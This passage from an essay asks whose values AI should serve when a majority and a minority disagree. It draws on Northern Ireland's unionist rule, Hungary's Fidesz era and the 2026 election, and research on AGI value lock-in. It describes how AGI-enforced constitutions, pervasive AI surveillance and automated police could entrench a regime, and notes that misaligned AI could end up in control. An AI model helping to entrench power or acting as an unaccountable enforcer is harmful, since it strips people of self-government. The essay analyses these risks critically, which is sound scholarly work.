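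Pettigrew argues that asking people both before and after a change does not work either. For a society, this stricter test would also have blocked much moral progress, since most white Southerners in 1850 would not have approved abolition in advance.

Weighting past, present and future opinion avoids giving anyone a veto, but it is harder to do for a country than for a person. Suppose 90% of people supported a policy in the past, 70% support it now and 40% are likely to support it in 30 years. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, average support is 65%. With weights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, it is 47%, so whoever sets the weights decides the outcome. The 40% is also uncertain because, unlike the other two figures, it depends on what the AI does in the meantime. If keeping the policy would produce citizens who liked it, and repealing it would produce citizens who were glad it had gone, future opinion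 would support either choice.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. This target depends less on what people happen to think. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gave him box B would serve what he really wanted.

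Moral questions are harder, and Yudkowsky identified three things that make such an extrapolation less reliable. The result may be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or be so far from Fred's present views that he could not understand it ("distance"). Where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, the AI would consider how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people share it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the 3 million might prevail over the 7 million.

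The danger is that someone will claim to know what people would want and overrule what they say. Yudkowsky thought that if a person has heard an argument and still disagrees, other people should accept that answer, and he distrusted any politician who claimed to follow a person's deeper wishes while that person protested. He thought different precautions applied to an AI. But in the country of 10 million, politicians control the AI, so his warning about politicians applies.

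Forecasts of opinion raise a further problem, because an AI that acts on one can make it come true. Suppose that, left alone, 40% of the country would support assisted dying in 20 years' time, but the AI wrongly forecasts 60%. It starts teaching, advising and drafting laws to suit that future majority, and people get used to the result. Let U be the support there would have been without the AI, F the forecast and k the AI's influence, from 0 to 1. A simple version of the outcome is

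actual support = (1 − k) × U + k × F

If k is 0.8, support ends up at 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60, or 56%. The forecast seems to have missed by 4 points, but it was wrong by 20. If k were 1, every forecast would come true, and the AI's perfect record would be worthless as evidence.

The forecast could just as easily be too low. If an AI had acted on what most experts expected of the same-sex marriage campaign in 2008, it might have slowed the change in opinion and made their expectations appear correct.

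Yudkowsky's proposal includes a partial safeguard. He wanted the AI to need much stronger evidence to steer people towards a particular future than to stop them from doing something they would regret. He also wanted it to leave options open where people's future wishes were unpredictable. A forecast that many citizens may come to regret a policy would then be a reason to keep the policy reversible, but not to impose the opposite policy. This seems the safest use for such forecasts, but it would still fail some people. An enslaved person in 1850 would have gained little from a system that only kept the question of slavery open.

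### Fixed standards in place of preferences

Another answer is that AI should not take its basic standards from any majority. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people's approval is a poor guide because people reward flattery over correction and like sharing false stories. They want developers to train AI to be competent, meaning that it solves people's actual problems, within three fixed limits: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI may not break a limit to get a better result. Within these limits, it can adapt to different cultures and different legitimate views about what matters most.

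The limits can conflict. When the law requires an AI to leave something out, as European privacy rules sometimes do, Kazeev and Phan think the AI should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission. If a law required false statements, they think the AI should stay silent where that was legal. Where it wasn't, the developer would have to obey or leave the market. They also rule out lies meant to help, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it.

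Requiring an AI system to be honest and accurate would do a lot to protect people's ability to change their minds later. The system could not invent evidence for the 70%'s view, exaggerate how many people shared it, or mislead the 3 million for their own good. Future citizens would have a better chance of finding out that their parents had been wrong.

Lawfulness protects them much less, because the majority writes the laws. Kazeev and Phan use the term mainly to mean that an AI should not help people commit fraud, pay bribes or escape legitimate courts. They do not claim that every law is just, or that an AI must carry out every lawful request. An AI that followed their principle could have refused to hunt people who had escaped from slavery, but if it also refused to help anyone break the law, it could not have told those people how to reach Canada.

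Fixed standards also leave most of the original question unanswered. An honest, accurate and lawful AI could serve either side on assisted dying, so somebody would still have to decide whose view it acted on. The standards might also eventually need changing. People in 2026 may have an incomplete idea of what honesty requires of a machine, just as earlier generations had incomplete ideas of who deserved rights, and standards that no majority could change would make any such mistake permanent.

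## How elected majorities have dismantled opposition

Elected majorities tried to make their rule permanent long before AI. In Northern Ireland, the Ulster Unionist Party won every election to the regional parliament from 1921 until the British government suspended it in 1972. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used a landslide in 2010 to stay in power for 16 years, then lost heavily in April 2026. Both governments kept holding elections and entrenched themselves mostly by passing laws.

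### Northern Ireland, 1921–1972

When Britain partitioned Ireland in 1921, it gave six north-eastern counties their own parliament, which later met at Stormont. About two-thirds of the people there were Protestants, most of them unionists who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. Most of the Catholic third were nationalists who wanted a united Ireland. Few people changed sides, so the unionists could expect to win honest elections. They took 40 of the 52 seats in the first one.

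Britain had required proportional representation in Northern Ireland partly to protect the Catholic minority, since it gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. The unionist government abolished it for local councils in 1922, after nationalists had won control of several. The British government delayed the law for about two months, then gave way when the unionist government threatened to resign.

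In 1929 the government abolished proportional representation for its own parliament too. This hardly hurt the nationalists, who won 11 seats, compared with 12 in 1925. But the Labour Party, which sought votes from workers of both religions, fell from three seats to one. The prime minister, James Craig, wanted voters to choose only between supporting the union and opposing it. Protestants who supported the union disagreed about much else, but voting on those other issues became riskier under the new system because splitting the unionist vote could let a nationalist win.

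Where nationalists outnumbered unionists locally, the unionists relied on boundaries. The Cameron Commission, an official inquiry, published these figures in 1969 for the council of Londonderry, which nationalists call Derry:

| Ward | Catholic voters | Other voters | Councillors |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 10,047 | 1,138 | 8 non-unionists |
| North | 2,530 | 3,946 | 8 unionists |
| Waterside | 1,852 | 3,697 | 4 unionists |

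Catholics made up 62% of the voters, but unionists held 12 of the 20 seats. Only householders and their spouses could vote in council elections, though some companies also had up to six votes. These rules excluded about a quarter of the people who could vote for the Stormont parliament, including many poor Protestants. Councils also allocated public housing. A new tenancy could create two voters, and some councils chose tenants accordingly.

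In Northern Ireland, a 1922 law let ministers ban meetings and imprison people without trial. In five decades, nationalist members of parliament got one bill of their own passed, an act to protect wild birds. Catholics had larger families and might eventually have become the majority, but they also emigrated more, and their share of the population rose only from about 34% in 1926 to 35% in 1961.

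In the late 1960s a civil rights movement in Northern Ireland began demanding equal votes and fair housing instead of a united Ireland. On 5 October 1968, police in Derry beat marchers in front of a television camera. Under pressure from the British government, the unionist government announced reforms within weeks and conceded equal votes in council elections the next year. The reforms divided unionists, and violence grew. In August 1971 the unionist government began imprisoning suspected militants without trial. It used outdated lists and arrested many people who had nothing to do with the violence, and the violence then got worse. In January 1972 British soldiers shot 13 people dead at a march in Derry. The British government demanded control of security, and when the unionist ministers refused, it suspended their parliament in March.

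The unionists never lost a Stormont election. The British Parliament could have overruled them at any time, but it left them largely alone for nearly 50 years.

White politicians in Mississippi entrenched themselves for longer, even though white people were a minority in the state when they began. Black people made up more than half of the population in 1890, when a new constitution introduced a poll tax and a literacy test that local registrars could apply as they liked. In 1964 only about 7% of Black adults were registered to vote. A higher level of government again stepped in after decades of leaving the matter alone. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and by 1967 about 60% of Black adults were registered.

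### Hungary's two-thirds majority, 2010–2022

Fidesz won 53% of the vote in 2010, which Hungary's electoral system turned into 68% of the seats. A two-thirds vote in parliament's single chamber could amend the constitution, so the new majority could change any rule that limited it. Fidesz amended the constitution 12 times in its first year (Kim Lane Scheppele, *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, 2022). One amendment removed the requirement that four-fifths of parliament approve a new constitution. Fidesz then drafted a new constitution in private and passed it after nine days of debate, with no votes from other parties.

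Hungary's Fidesz government redrew the electoral districts so that the smallest, in areas that favoured the party, had about 60,000 voters and the largest, in opposition areas, had about 90,000. It also abolished the second round of voting, so a candidate could win a district with far less than half the vote if the opposition was divided.

Another change was "winner compensation". Hungarians vote once for a local candidate and once for a national party list. Suppose party X beats party Y in a district by 400 votes to 200. The old rules added Y's 200 losing votes to its national list, to make up for the defeat. The new rules also added 199 votes to X's list, because X had needed only 201 to win. According to Scheppele, this gave Fidesz five or six extra seats at each of the next three elections, enough each time to lift it to the two-thirds of parliament needed to change the constitution.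 In 2014 it won 91% of the districts with 45% of the vote. In both 2014 and 2018, it won its two-thirds majority with less than half the vote.

In Hungary, the Fidesz government changed the election rules again whenever the opposition found a way around them. Parties could do better by uniting, so the government set a higher threshold for joint lists to enter parliament. In 2020 it also required any party with a national list to run candidates in at least 71 of the 106 districts. Six parties united anyway for the 2022 election. A new law then let people register in districts where they did not live, and more than 157,000 did. Fidesz had a database of its supporters and could direct them to close races, but the published results don't show how many seats this decided.

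The government also used its money to control the press. It withdrew state advertising from critical outlets, and once they were struggling, Orbán's friends bought many of them cheaply. The government then resumed advertising in them. In 2018, loyal owners donated more than 500 outlets to a single foundation. The opposition's candidate for prime minister in 2022 got five minutes on public television. In poor villages, many people depended on public jobs that Fidesz mayors handed out, and some feared losing them if they voted against the party.

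Scheppele concluded in 2022 that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the election rules. She thought a shortage of money might be the one threat he could not prevent.

### The steps of backsliding and what AI would make cheaper

In *Autocratic Legalism*, Scheppele (2018) uses the title term to describe how elected leaders draw on their mandate and change the law to remove the limits on their own rule. The political scientist Javier Corrales had coined the term to describe Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela. Scheppele writes that such leaders come to power with "a phalanx of lawyers" instead of soldiers.

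The changes these governments make are hard to oppose because each one can look normal, and people who expect a military takeover may see nothing wrong. When Orbán added judges to the Constitutional Court, he also let individual citizens bring complaints to it, so critics could not be sure whether he was packing the court or helping it handle a heavier workload. Such governments tolerate a few weak parties and small newspapers. Their opponents are more likely to lose a job or a lease than to go to prison, and many leave the country.

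In a 2016 essay, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo described how democratic backsliding, the weakening of democratic institutions, had changed since the Cold War. Coups and ballot-stuffing had become less common. Instead, elected leaders were weakening courts and other checks on their power one at a time, which she called executive aggrandizement, and tilting elections long before polling day. Huq and Ginsburg (2018) likewise found that the risk of sudden democratic collapse had fallen over the previous quarter-century, while the risk of gradual erosion had risen sharply.

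The steps don't have to come in a fixed order, but each can make the next easier. A friendly court is less likely to strike down a new electoral map, and winning under that map gives the government time to appoint more judges. The last column of the table is conjecture.

| Step | Labour or information it required | What AI would make cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the basic rules | Lawyers to draft a constitution and hundreds of laws | Drafting, and finding clauses that opponents could use |
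| Taking over the courts | Loyal candidates, and time: Hungary's Constitutional Court took three years | Predicting from a candidate's past work how they would rule |
| Tilting elections | Knowledge of how each area votes, and new laws when opponents adapted | Testing millions of maps and rules against every likely opposition strategy |
| Controlling the news | Money, friendly owners and compliant editors | Writing the coverage and adjusting it to each reader |
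| Putting pressure on voters | Mayors, councillors and registrars who knew people personally | Tracking each person's job, housing and likely vote |
| Watching rivals | Agents, informers and up-to-date lists | Reading messages and keeping the lists current |

AI would help least with drawing electoral boundaries, since Derry's unionists did that by hand in the 1930s. It would matter more for tasks that needed thousands of local helpers, such as the mayors who decided which villagers got work. Those helpers could be lazy, take bribes or talk to journalists, and a government that needed fewer of them would have fewer people who could expose it.

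However, the biggest constraints on Fidesz were legal authority and money. It got the authority from the 2010 election, and AI could not have replaced that. Fidesz also had some of these tools by 2026, yet the opposition won that year's election. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the international body that observed the election, reports misuse of voters' personal data and AI-generated videos that stoked fear of an opposition victory.

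### The election of 12 April 2026

Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won the election. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) reports that the final result gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats, Fidesz 52 and the far-right Mi Hazánk 6. Tisza won 53.2% of the list vote and 96 of the 106 districts. Turnout was 79.6%, the highest in any Hungarian parliamentary election since 1990, according to KSH's *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary* (2026).

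Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that the result was nearly the reverse of 2022, when 54% of the vote gave Fidesz 68% of the seats. This time, 53% gave Tisza 71%. Fidesz had assumed that it would always be the largest party and always face a divided opposition. Kelemen (2026) notes in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* that Fidesz's seat bonus went to Magyar once he had united its opponents. Tisza would have won without the bonus, and would have reached two-thirds of the seats even without winner compensation.

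Magyar had spent twenty years in Fidesz and knew how it won. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) says he held rallies in six or eight villages a day, in areas where earlier opposition campaigns had seldom gone. The security services infiltrated his campaign, and a Fidesz agent dated him for a time and recorded their conversations. When somebody released a photograph of a hotel bed and hinted that a video would follow, his supporters flooded social media with AI-generated pictures of Orbán in bed with Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. A real video would have been hard to tell from the fakes, and none appeared.

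Scheppele also thinks the rallies grew because people saw how many others wanted change and became less afraid. Kuran's model of preference falsification predicts this, but the rallies don't show how many people had been hiding their views and how many had changed them. Kelemen argues that living standards gave voters a reason to change their views, because they had tolerated corruption while they were getting richer and stopped when growth stalled. The European Union had begun suspending funds to Hungary at the end of 2022, which hurt the economy and the network of allies that Orbán paid for with EU money.

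The observers found no level playing field, but they judged almost every count they watched to be sound. Orbán conceded on election night.

Many former voters of Hungary's left-wing, liberal and green parties backed a centre-right party to remove the Fidesz government. As a result, according to Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026), the new parliament is the first since 1990 without a left-wing, liberal or green party.

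### What the new majority has done

Fidesz had prepared for losing an election. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) explains that many of its appointees had terms of six, nine or twelve years and could outlast the new government. A Fiscal Council of three Fidesz appointees could block the budget by majority vote. If parliament then missed the 31 March budget deadline, the president, also chosen by Fidesz, could dissolve parliament. Many policies also required a two-thirds vote to change, so an opposition that won only a simple majority could have taken office without being able to do much.

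Scheppele expected the president and the Constitutional Court to block the most important reforms. But Tisza used its two-thirds majority to amend the constitution, first in June and then much more extensively in July. The July amendment passed by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session (bne IntelliNews, *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*, 2026).

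OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), by a Polish research institute, sets out the main changes:

- Nobody may serve as prime minister for more than eight years, which bars Orbán from returning.
- President Tamás Sulyok lost his post, and an age limit removed four of the 15 Constitutional Court judges, including the court's president.
- The Fiscal Council lost its veto, and fewer laws now need a two-thirds vote.
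- The Constitutional Court regained its full power to review laws on taxes and budgets.
- Members of parliament may serve at most 12 years, starting from the next election.

The government also replaced the managers of public television, set up an office to recover state assets, and said it would stop state advertising in the pro-Fidesz foundation's outlets.

In *Hungary* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process and were reminiscent of the Fidesz era. In *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, Gizińska (2026) reported critics' fear that any later two-thirds majority could remove officials the same way. The parliamentary term limit will bar 22 of the 52 Fidesz MPs from standing again.

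Some of these changes also weaken the new majority. The eight-year limit applies to Magyar, the court can now strike down Tisza's budgets, and a future government with a simple majority will be able to reverse more of Tisza's laws. In July a senior Tisza politician said the party wanted an electoral system that would make any two-thirds majority less likely, according to Noviny.sk's *Maďarská strana Tisza plánuje zmenu. Chce obmedziť možnosť získať ústavnú väčšinu* (2026). The plan would be much stronger evidence of restraint if it became law.

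Scheppele cites research on democracies that fell to autocratic rule and then recovered over the past thirty years. The research found that 90% of them slid back towards autocracy within five years.

### Which of these endings AI could prevent

These two cases may make permanent rule look harder than it is, because both governments fell and a study of how entrenched governments ended leaves out those still in power. Neither government had AI that could do most of the work listed in the table, and each depended on an outside power that eventually turned against it.

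A government with powerful AI could prevent only some defections from the ruling side. Before Magyar, the businessman Lajos Simicska turned his media companies against Orbán ahead of the 2018 election. He gave them up and left the country after threats to his life. AI could let a government rely on fewer media owners and local bosses, and might help it notice their doubts sooner. But Fidesz had agents close to Magyar and still could not stop him. A government with AI would also still need senior politicians, and whether they would stay loyal is part of the larger question of whether a majority would hold together.

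A government would find it harder to resist an outside body that has legal power over it. AI would not have taken away the British Parliament's right to suspend Northern Ireland's parliament at Stormont. But London acted only after television showed police beating civil rights marchers in 1968 and violence had grown for years. If an AI system had let the unionists deny Catholics houses and votes without batons or mass arrests, London might have gone on ignoring Northern Ireland. A government whose economy ran on AI might also worry less about losing foreign funds, unless it needed foreign chips.

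AI might help a ruling party most by preventing economic failure. If Kelemen is right that Hungarians put up with corruption while their incomes grew, a government that used AI to keep incomes growing could have kept many of the voters Fidesz lost, without having to deceive or frighten them. Prosperity would have helped the unionists less, because their opponents wanted equal votes as well as better houses.

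Whether votes are counted honestly depends on what a government is willing to do, or thinks it can get away with. In Venezuela in 2024, the electoral authorities declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. Tally sheets that the opposition had collected from most polling stations showed its candidate winning by about two to one, but Maduro began another term anyway. AI could make such fraud unnecessary by warning a government of defeat while it could still change the election rules. Fidesz had seen the polls and had redrawn more than a third of the districts in 2024, but it kept a seat bonus that would help whichever party came first. While Fidesz still had the votes to change the rules, an AI system testing them against the polls would probably have shown that the bonus could go to an opponent.

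The seat bonus went to Tisza because it rewarded whichever party was largest. An AI system aligned to the wishes of the current majority could likewise have started serving Tisza's voters. One built to serve the values that Fidesz wrote into its 2011 constitution would have kept serving those values after the election, and Magyar would have had to find a way to switch it off.

The 7 million in the country of 10 million resemble the unionists more than Fidesz's voters. The unionists were a real majority on the question that divided Northern Ireland, and few of them changed their minds. Hungarians could remove Fidesz once enough of them wanted to, but Northern Ireland's Catholics could not have outvoted the unionists even under fair rules and had to wait for London to intervene. The 3 million dissenters have no higher parliament to intervene for them.

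## How AI could preserve a political order

The unionists governed Northern Ireland for 51 years and Fidesz governed Hungary for 16, using ordinary laws and human officials. A majority that wanted its values to stay in force for many centuries would have to deal with the usual causes of a government's fall. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, lists four of these causes and argues that AGI could largely remove them. The last column of the table extends this argument to the country of 10 million.

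| What ended past orders | Example | What AGI could change | Could the country of 10 million do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals | No |
| Ageing and death | New Soviet and Chinese leaders changed their predecessors' policies | AI systems need not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing | Yes, if the technology exists |
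| New technology and social change | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant government could control new technology until nothing major was left to invent | Only by falling behind other countries |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launched coups or let them happen | AI systems could replace soldiers, police and officials | Probably |

Removing three of these four causes would still leave a government far from permanent. If each cause independently had a 1% chance of ending the government in any year, the government would have an even chance of surviving for about 17 years. With only one cause left, it would have an even chance of surviving for about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the total annual risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

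Finnveden and colleagues think a government could bring the risk down that far if it did three things: preserve a detailed record of its values without loss, have AGI systems interpret and carry out those values faithfully, and prevent anyone from disrupting those systems. This is only a claim about feasibility, and it assumes that most of the world's major powers agree.

### Storing the majority's values

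A written constitution preserves only a small part of what its drafters thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. But a government could have an AGI question citizens at length about difficult cases, then store the AGI so that it could later estimate what those citizens would have said about new ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this as a way to store and copy an entire regime.

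Computers can copy an AI system exactly, and comparing several copies reveals any digit that has changed in one of them. Keeping copies in different places also protects them from local disasters. Suppose a country keeps a copy in each of five data centres and replaces any lost copies at the end of each year. If each data centre has a 1% chance of burning down in any year, and the fires are independent, the chance of losing all five copies in one year is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion. Over a million years, the chance is about one in 10,000.

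In a small country, a single war could destroy every data centre, so the losses might not be independent. Apart from that, the claim about storage is the easiest part of the argument to accept.

### Getting AI systems to carry them out

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government could use such a record. It would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, then design its police and military robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AGI. From time to time, it would reload the original AGI to check that newer systems, which had gone on learning, still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The scheme is close to the opposite of Jefferson's proposal that laws expire after 19 years.

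This assumes that developers can make an AGI that reliably serves a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved this problem, but they think a dominant government would face an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, and its values would only need to roughly match the founders', since passing values down through many human generations is imperfect too. The government could also use very slow and expensive testing methods, because it could ban any competing AI. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if the problem is never solved, misaligned AI systems will end up in control, and ordinary politics would not return.

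The country of 10 million could not ban its neighbours' AI. If the neighbours used faster, less carefully tested systems, the country would have to take similar risks or accept becoming weaker.

Even a well-aligned system might change as it learned. The government could regularly restore it to an earlier version, have less experienced copies supervise it, and put difficult decisions to a vote among many systems. If 11 systems each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority would be wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes, which a vote cannot correct. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about faithful interpretation than about storage or defence, but they think a government could probably eliminate almost all drift.

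Cases may also arise that the founders never imagined. Suppose the 70% store their view on assisted dying, and 80 years later people can make conscious digital copies of themselves. One of these copies asks a doctor to delete it. The original AGI would have to learn 80 years of history before it could judge the request, and its answer might depend on what it learned first.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving many fresh copies of the AGI the facts of a case in different orders and letting them discuss it. If the copies still disagreed, the government could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and keep its systems away from such questions in future. At the extreme, it could halt technological progress and philosophical research.

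Stopping research would make old values much easier to apply, but people would lose whatever they might have discovered. As Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, institutions that keep studying moral questions might eventually reach similar conclusions wherever they started. A majority whose values would not survive such study could preserve them only by preventing it.

### Preventing rebellion

If AI systems did all the essential work, nobody could bring the government down by refusing to work. The commander of a loyal robot army would not have to wonder whether it would obey orders, as the commanders in Leipzig did about their troops in 1989. People could still attack the government, so it would have to watch them. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme arrangement in which every person has their own human-level AI watching them all the time.

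In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching everyone in the country of 10 million would cost:

$10 × 24 × 365 × 10 million = $876 billion a year

That is well above the national income of Sweden, which has about as many people. If the price fell 100-fold, the bill would be $8.76 billion, or $876 per person. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so this could become affordable fairly soon.

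Much less surveillance might be enough. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. It would have little reason to suppress ideas, because dissenters could not threaten it. The 3 million could then speak freely and persuade most of the 7 million, while the AI went on enforcing the old policy. The same technology could also protect a government that let people change its policies by voting, so the outcome would depend on what the founders told the AI to preserve.

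### Citizens who never die and rulers who keep renewing their power

MacAskill thinks AGI could stop younger generations from replacing older ones, either by speeding up medical research until people stopped ageing or by making it possible to run minds on computers. In his example, Stalin trains an AGI to imitate himself and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A majority would not need copies if nobody aged, because the same 7 million people who formed it could win every vote for centuries.

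It is less clear how much longer individual rulers would last. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis, in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they die of old age, but policy can change sharply after the death of one who kept power until the end.

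New citizens might also begin life with opinions that others chose for them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers select their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A population designed to support its rulers would do so sincerely, so the rulers would not need to monitor it. This could happen without a dictator if most parents chose to have children who shared the prevailing morality. Adults might alter themselves too, for example by making their faith immune to evidence, and social pressure could lead people who were not zealots to do the same.

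The power to create people could also overturn a majority. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that if every person in an alliance has one vote, the country that creates new people fastest can take control. It suggests fixing each country's voting power instead. In the country of 10 million, the dissenters would need just over 4 million digital citizens who agreed with them to outnumber the majority. Fixing each side's share of the vote at 70% and 30% would prevent this, but dissenters could then win over any number of people and still lose.

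A government would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. To last indefinitely, the government would also have to keep reducing its risk of failure in each period, even as new technology created new dangers. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would have a 48% chance of surviving seven periods, or 1,270 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the chance of never failing would be about 81%.

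### Competition from other countries

History so far gives little reason to expect any political order to last, but MacAskill argues that one still could, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) treats his wider claim, that societies are malleable early and rigid later, as contentious. A roulette ball settles because nothing keeps the wheel turning, whereas competition between countries might keep political orders changing indefinitely.

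In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Cities and nations outlive their members and still change, and software deteriorates even though anyone can copy it. His central objection to MacAskill is that immortal beings would still compete with each other, so permanent values would require one power to take over the world. Hanson doubts that any AI project will pull ahead fast enough to do so.

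Restoring old versions of an AI partly answers Hanson's argument, because a city cannot restore its citizens' earlier opinions, but a perfectly preserved AI could still lose to a better one.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives an example of competition imposing a way of life that almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and nearly everyone eventually had to farm. Assadi thinks competition could shape the future in the same way unless there is a world government, strong coordination between countries or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition always wins when all three are missing, then

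P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it are also missing. Someone who put each of them at 70% would have to accept at least a 34% chance that competition decides. Assadi does not endorse any particular figures. The formula also applies to permanent majority rule, because a majority would need at least one of the same three conditions to keep its values whatever its rivals did.

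A country that stopped developing would fall behind quickly. If its neighbours' economies grew by 3% a year while its own stood still, theirs would grow 19-fold in a century. The country might still be able to defend itself. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but much more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. Some people in the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, remained hunter-gatherers partly because farmers could not reach them until ships improved.

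Karnofsky suggests in *Weak point in "most important century"* that settlements in space might be similarly hard to attack. Whoever first settled a star system could then keep it, and their values might last as long as they wanted. MacAskill thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. In an isolated country on Earth, the 7 million might also begin to doubt their own policy for this reason, even if no neighbour threatened them.

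MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if countries agreed to leave each other alone, jointly built AI systems might enforce the treaty even if both sides came to regret it. Assadi doubts that rivals could trust systems they had built together. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while secretly cheating. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real weapon, so a country could take credit for dismantling weapons it still had. A treaty-enforcing AI would be far more complicated and might be much harder to check.

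### How a world government might arise

A world government would remove competition between states, but there has never been one. Assadi writes that one could form if countries gradually handed over power to international bodies, or if one country became strong enough to conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. A similar jump could give a country that already had 15% nearly all of it.

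MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to show how a small lead could become decisive. In ordinary exponential growth, an economy of size e^t that is one step ahead of another is always e times as large, or about 2.7 times. If growth itself speeds up, so that the economy's size is e^(t²), the ratio becomes

e^((t + 1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t + 1)

The leader is then about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. Forethought argues that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. If a company owned the project, the company's own government could seize it. If a government owned it, other countries could demand access by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Because nobody knows how to design a good world government, Forethought would prefer any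 such project to begin under temporary rules, with a fixed date for renegotiation.

The scenario depends on how fast AI progresses and how many countries share in that progress. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. Several countries could have one at about the same time, in which case perhaps none would dominate.

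Removing competition might not keep values fixed. A commenter on *decoupling deliberation from competition*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that good habits of reasoning spread largely because countries had to compete. If so, values might drift or regress in a world without rivals.

The majority in the country of 10 million would have little reason to welcome a world government. Its 7 million members are fewer than one in 1,000 of the world's people, so such a government would probably preserve other people's values. On its own, the country could store its values, automate its police and perhaps shape its children's opinions. That might keep the majority in control for generations, but only as long as stronger neighbours left the country alone.

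### Commitments that might be worth keeping

Some rules might be worth making permanent. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. An AI system that had enforced the 1794 decree would have spared hundreds of thousands of people from slavery. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights as worth protecting for a very long time, and Karnofsky, who finds lock-in frightening in general, makes a similar exception. Unlike a permanent policy on assisted dying, a ban on slavery also protects people who may later want to change other rules.

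MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from locking in a whole set of values. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to do this could easily lock in a set of values itself. This risk is serious even if the power is created only to ban slavery, because robots that could enforce the ban for a thousand years could enforce other laws for just as long.

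The wording of a permanent ban on slavery would also matter. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill warns that fixing today's best guesses forever could preserve errors nobody can yet see. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that companies might train AI systems to prefer servitude or to deny being sentient. If some of those systems were conscious, a ban that permanently defined slavery as owning a human being would not protect them. The founders could let later generations widen the ban but never narrow it. Somebody would still have to decide which changes widened it, and people could disagree, as when American slaveholders insisted that abolition would take away their own rights.

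## Whether a majority would hold together and keep control

A majority could split even after a government had stored its values and automated the police. The 7 million people who agree about assisted dying may agree about little else. They may also come to see an all-powerful majority as a danger to themselves, or discover that the people running the AI system no longer follow their instructions.

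### When the majority's wishes go in a circle

In 1785 Condorcet pointed out that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the AI system saves the country a lot of money, and three groups of equal size disagree about how to spend it.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | Hospitals | Schools | Housing |
| Parents | Schools | Housing | Hospitals |
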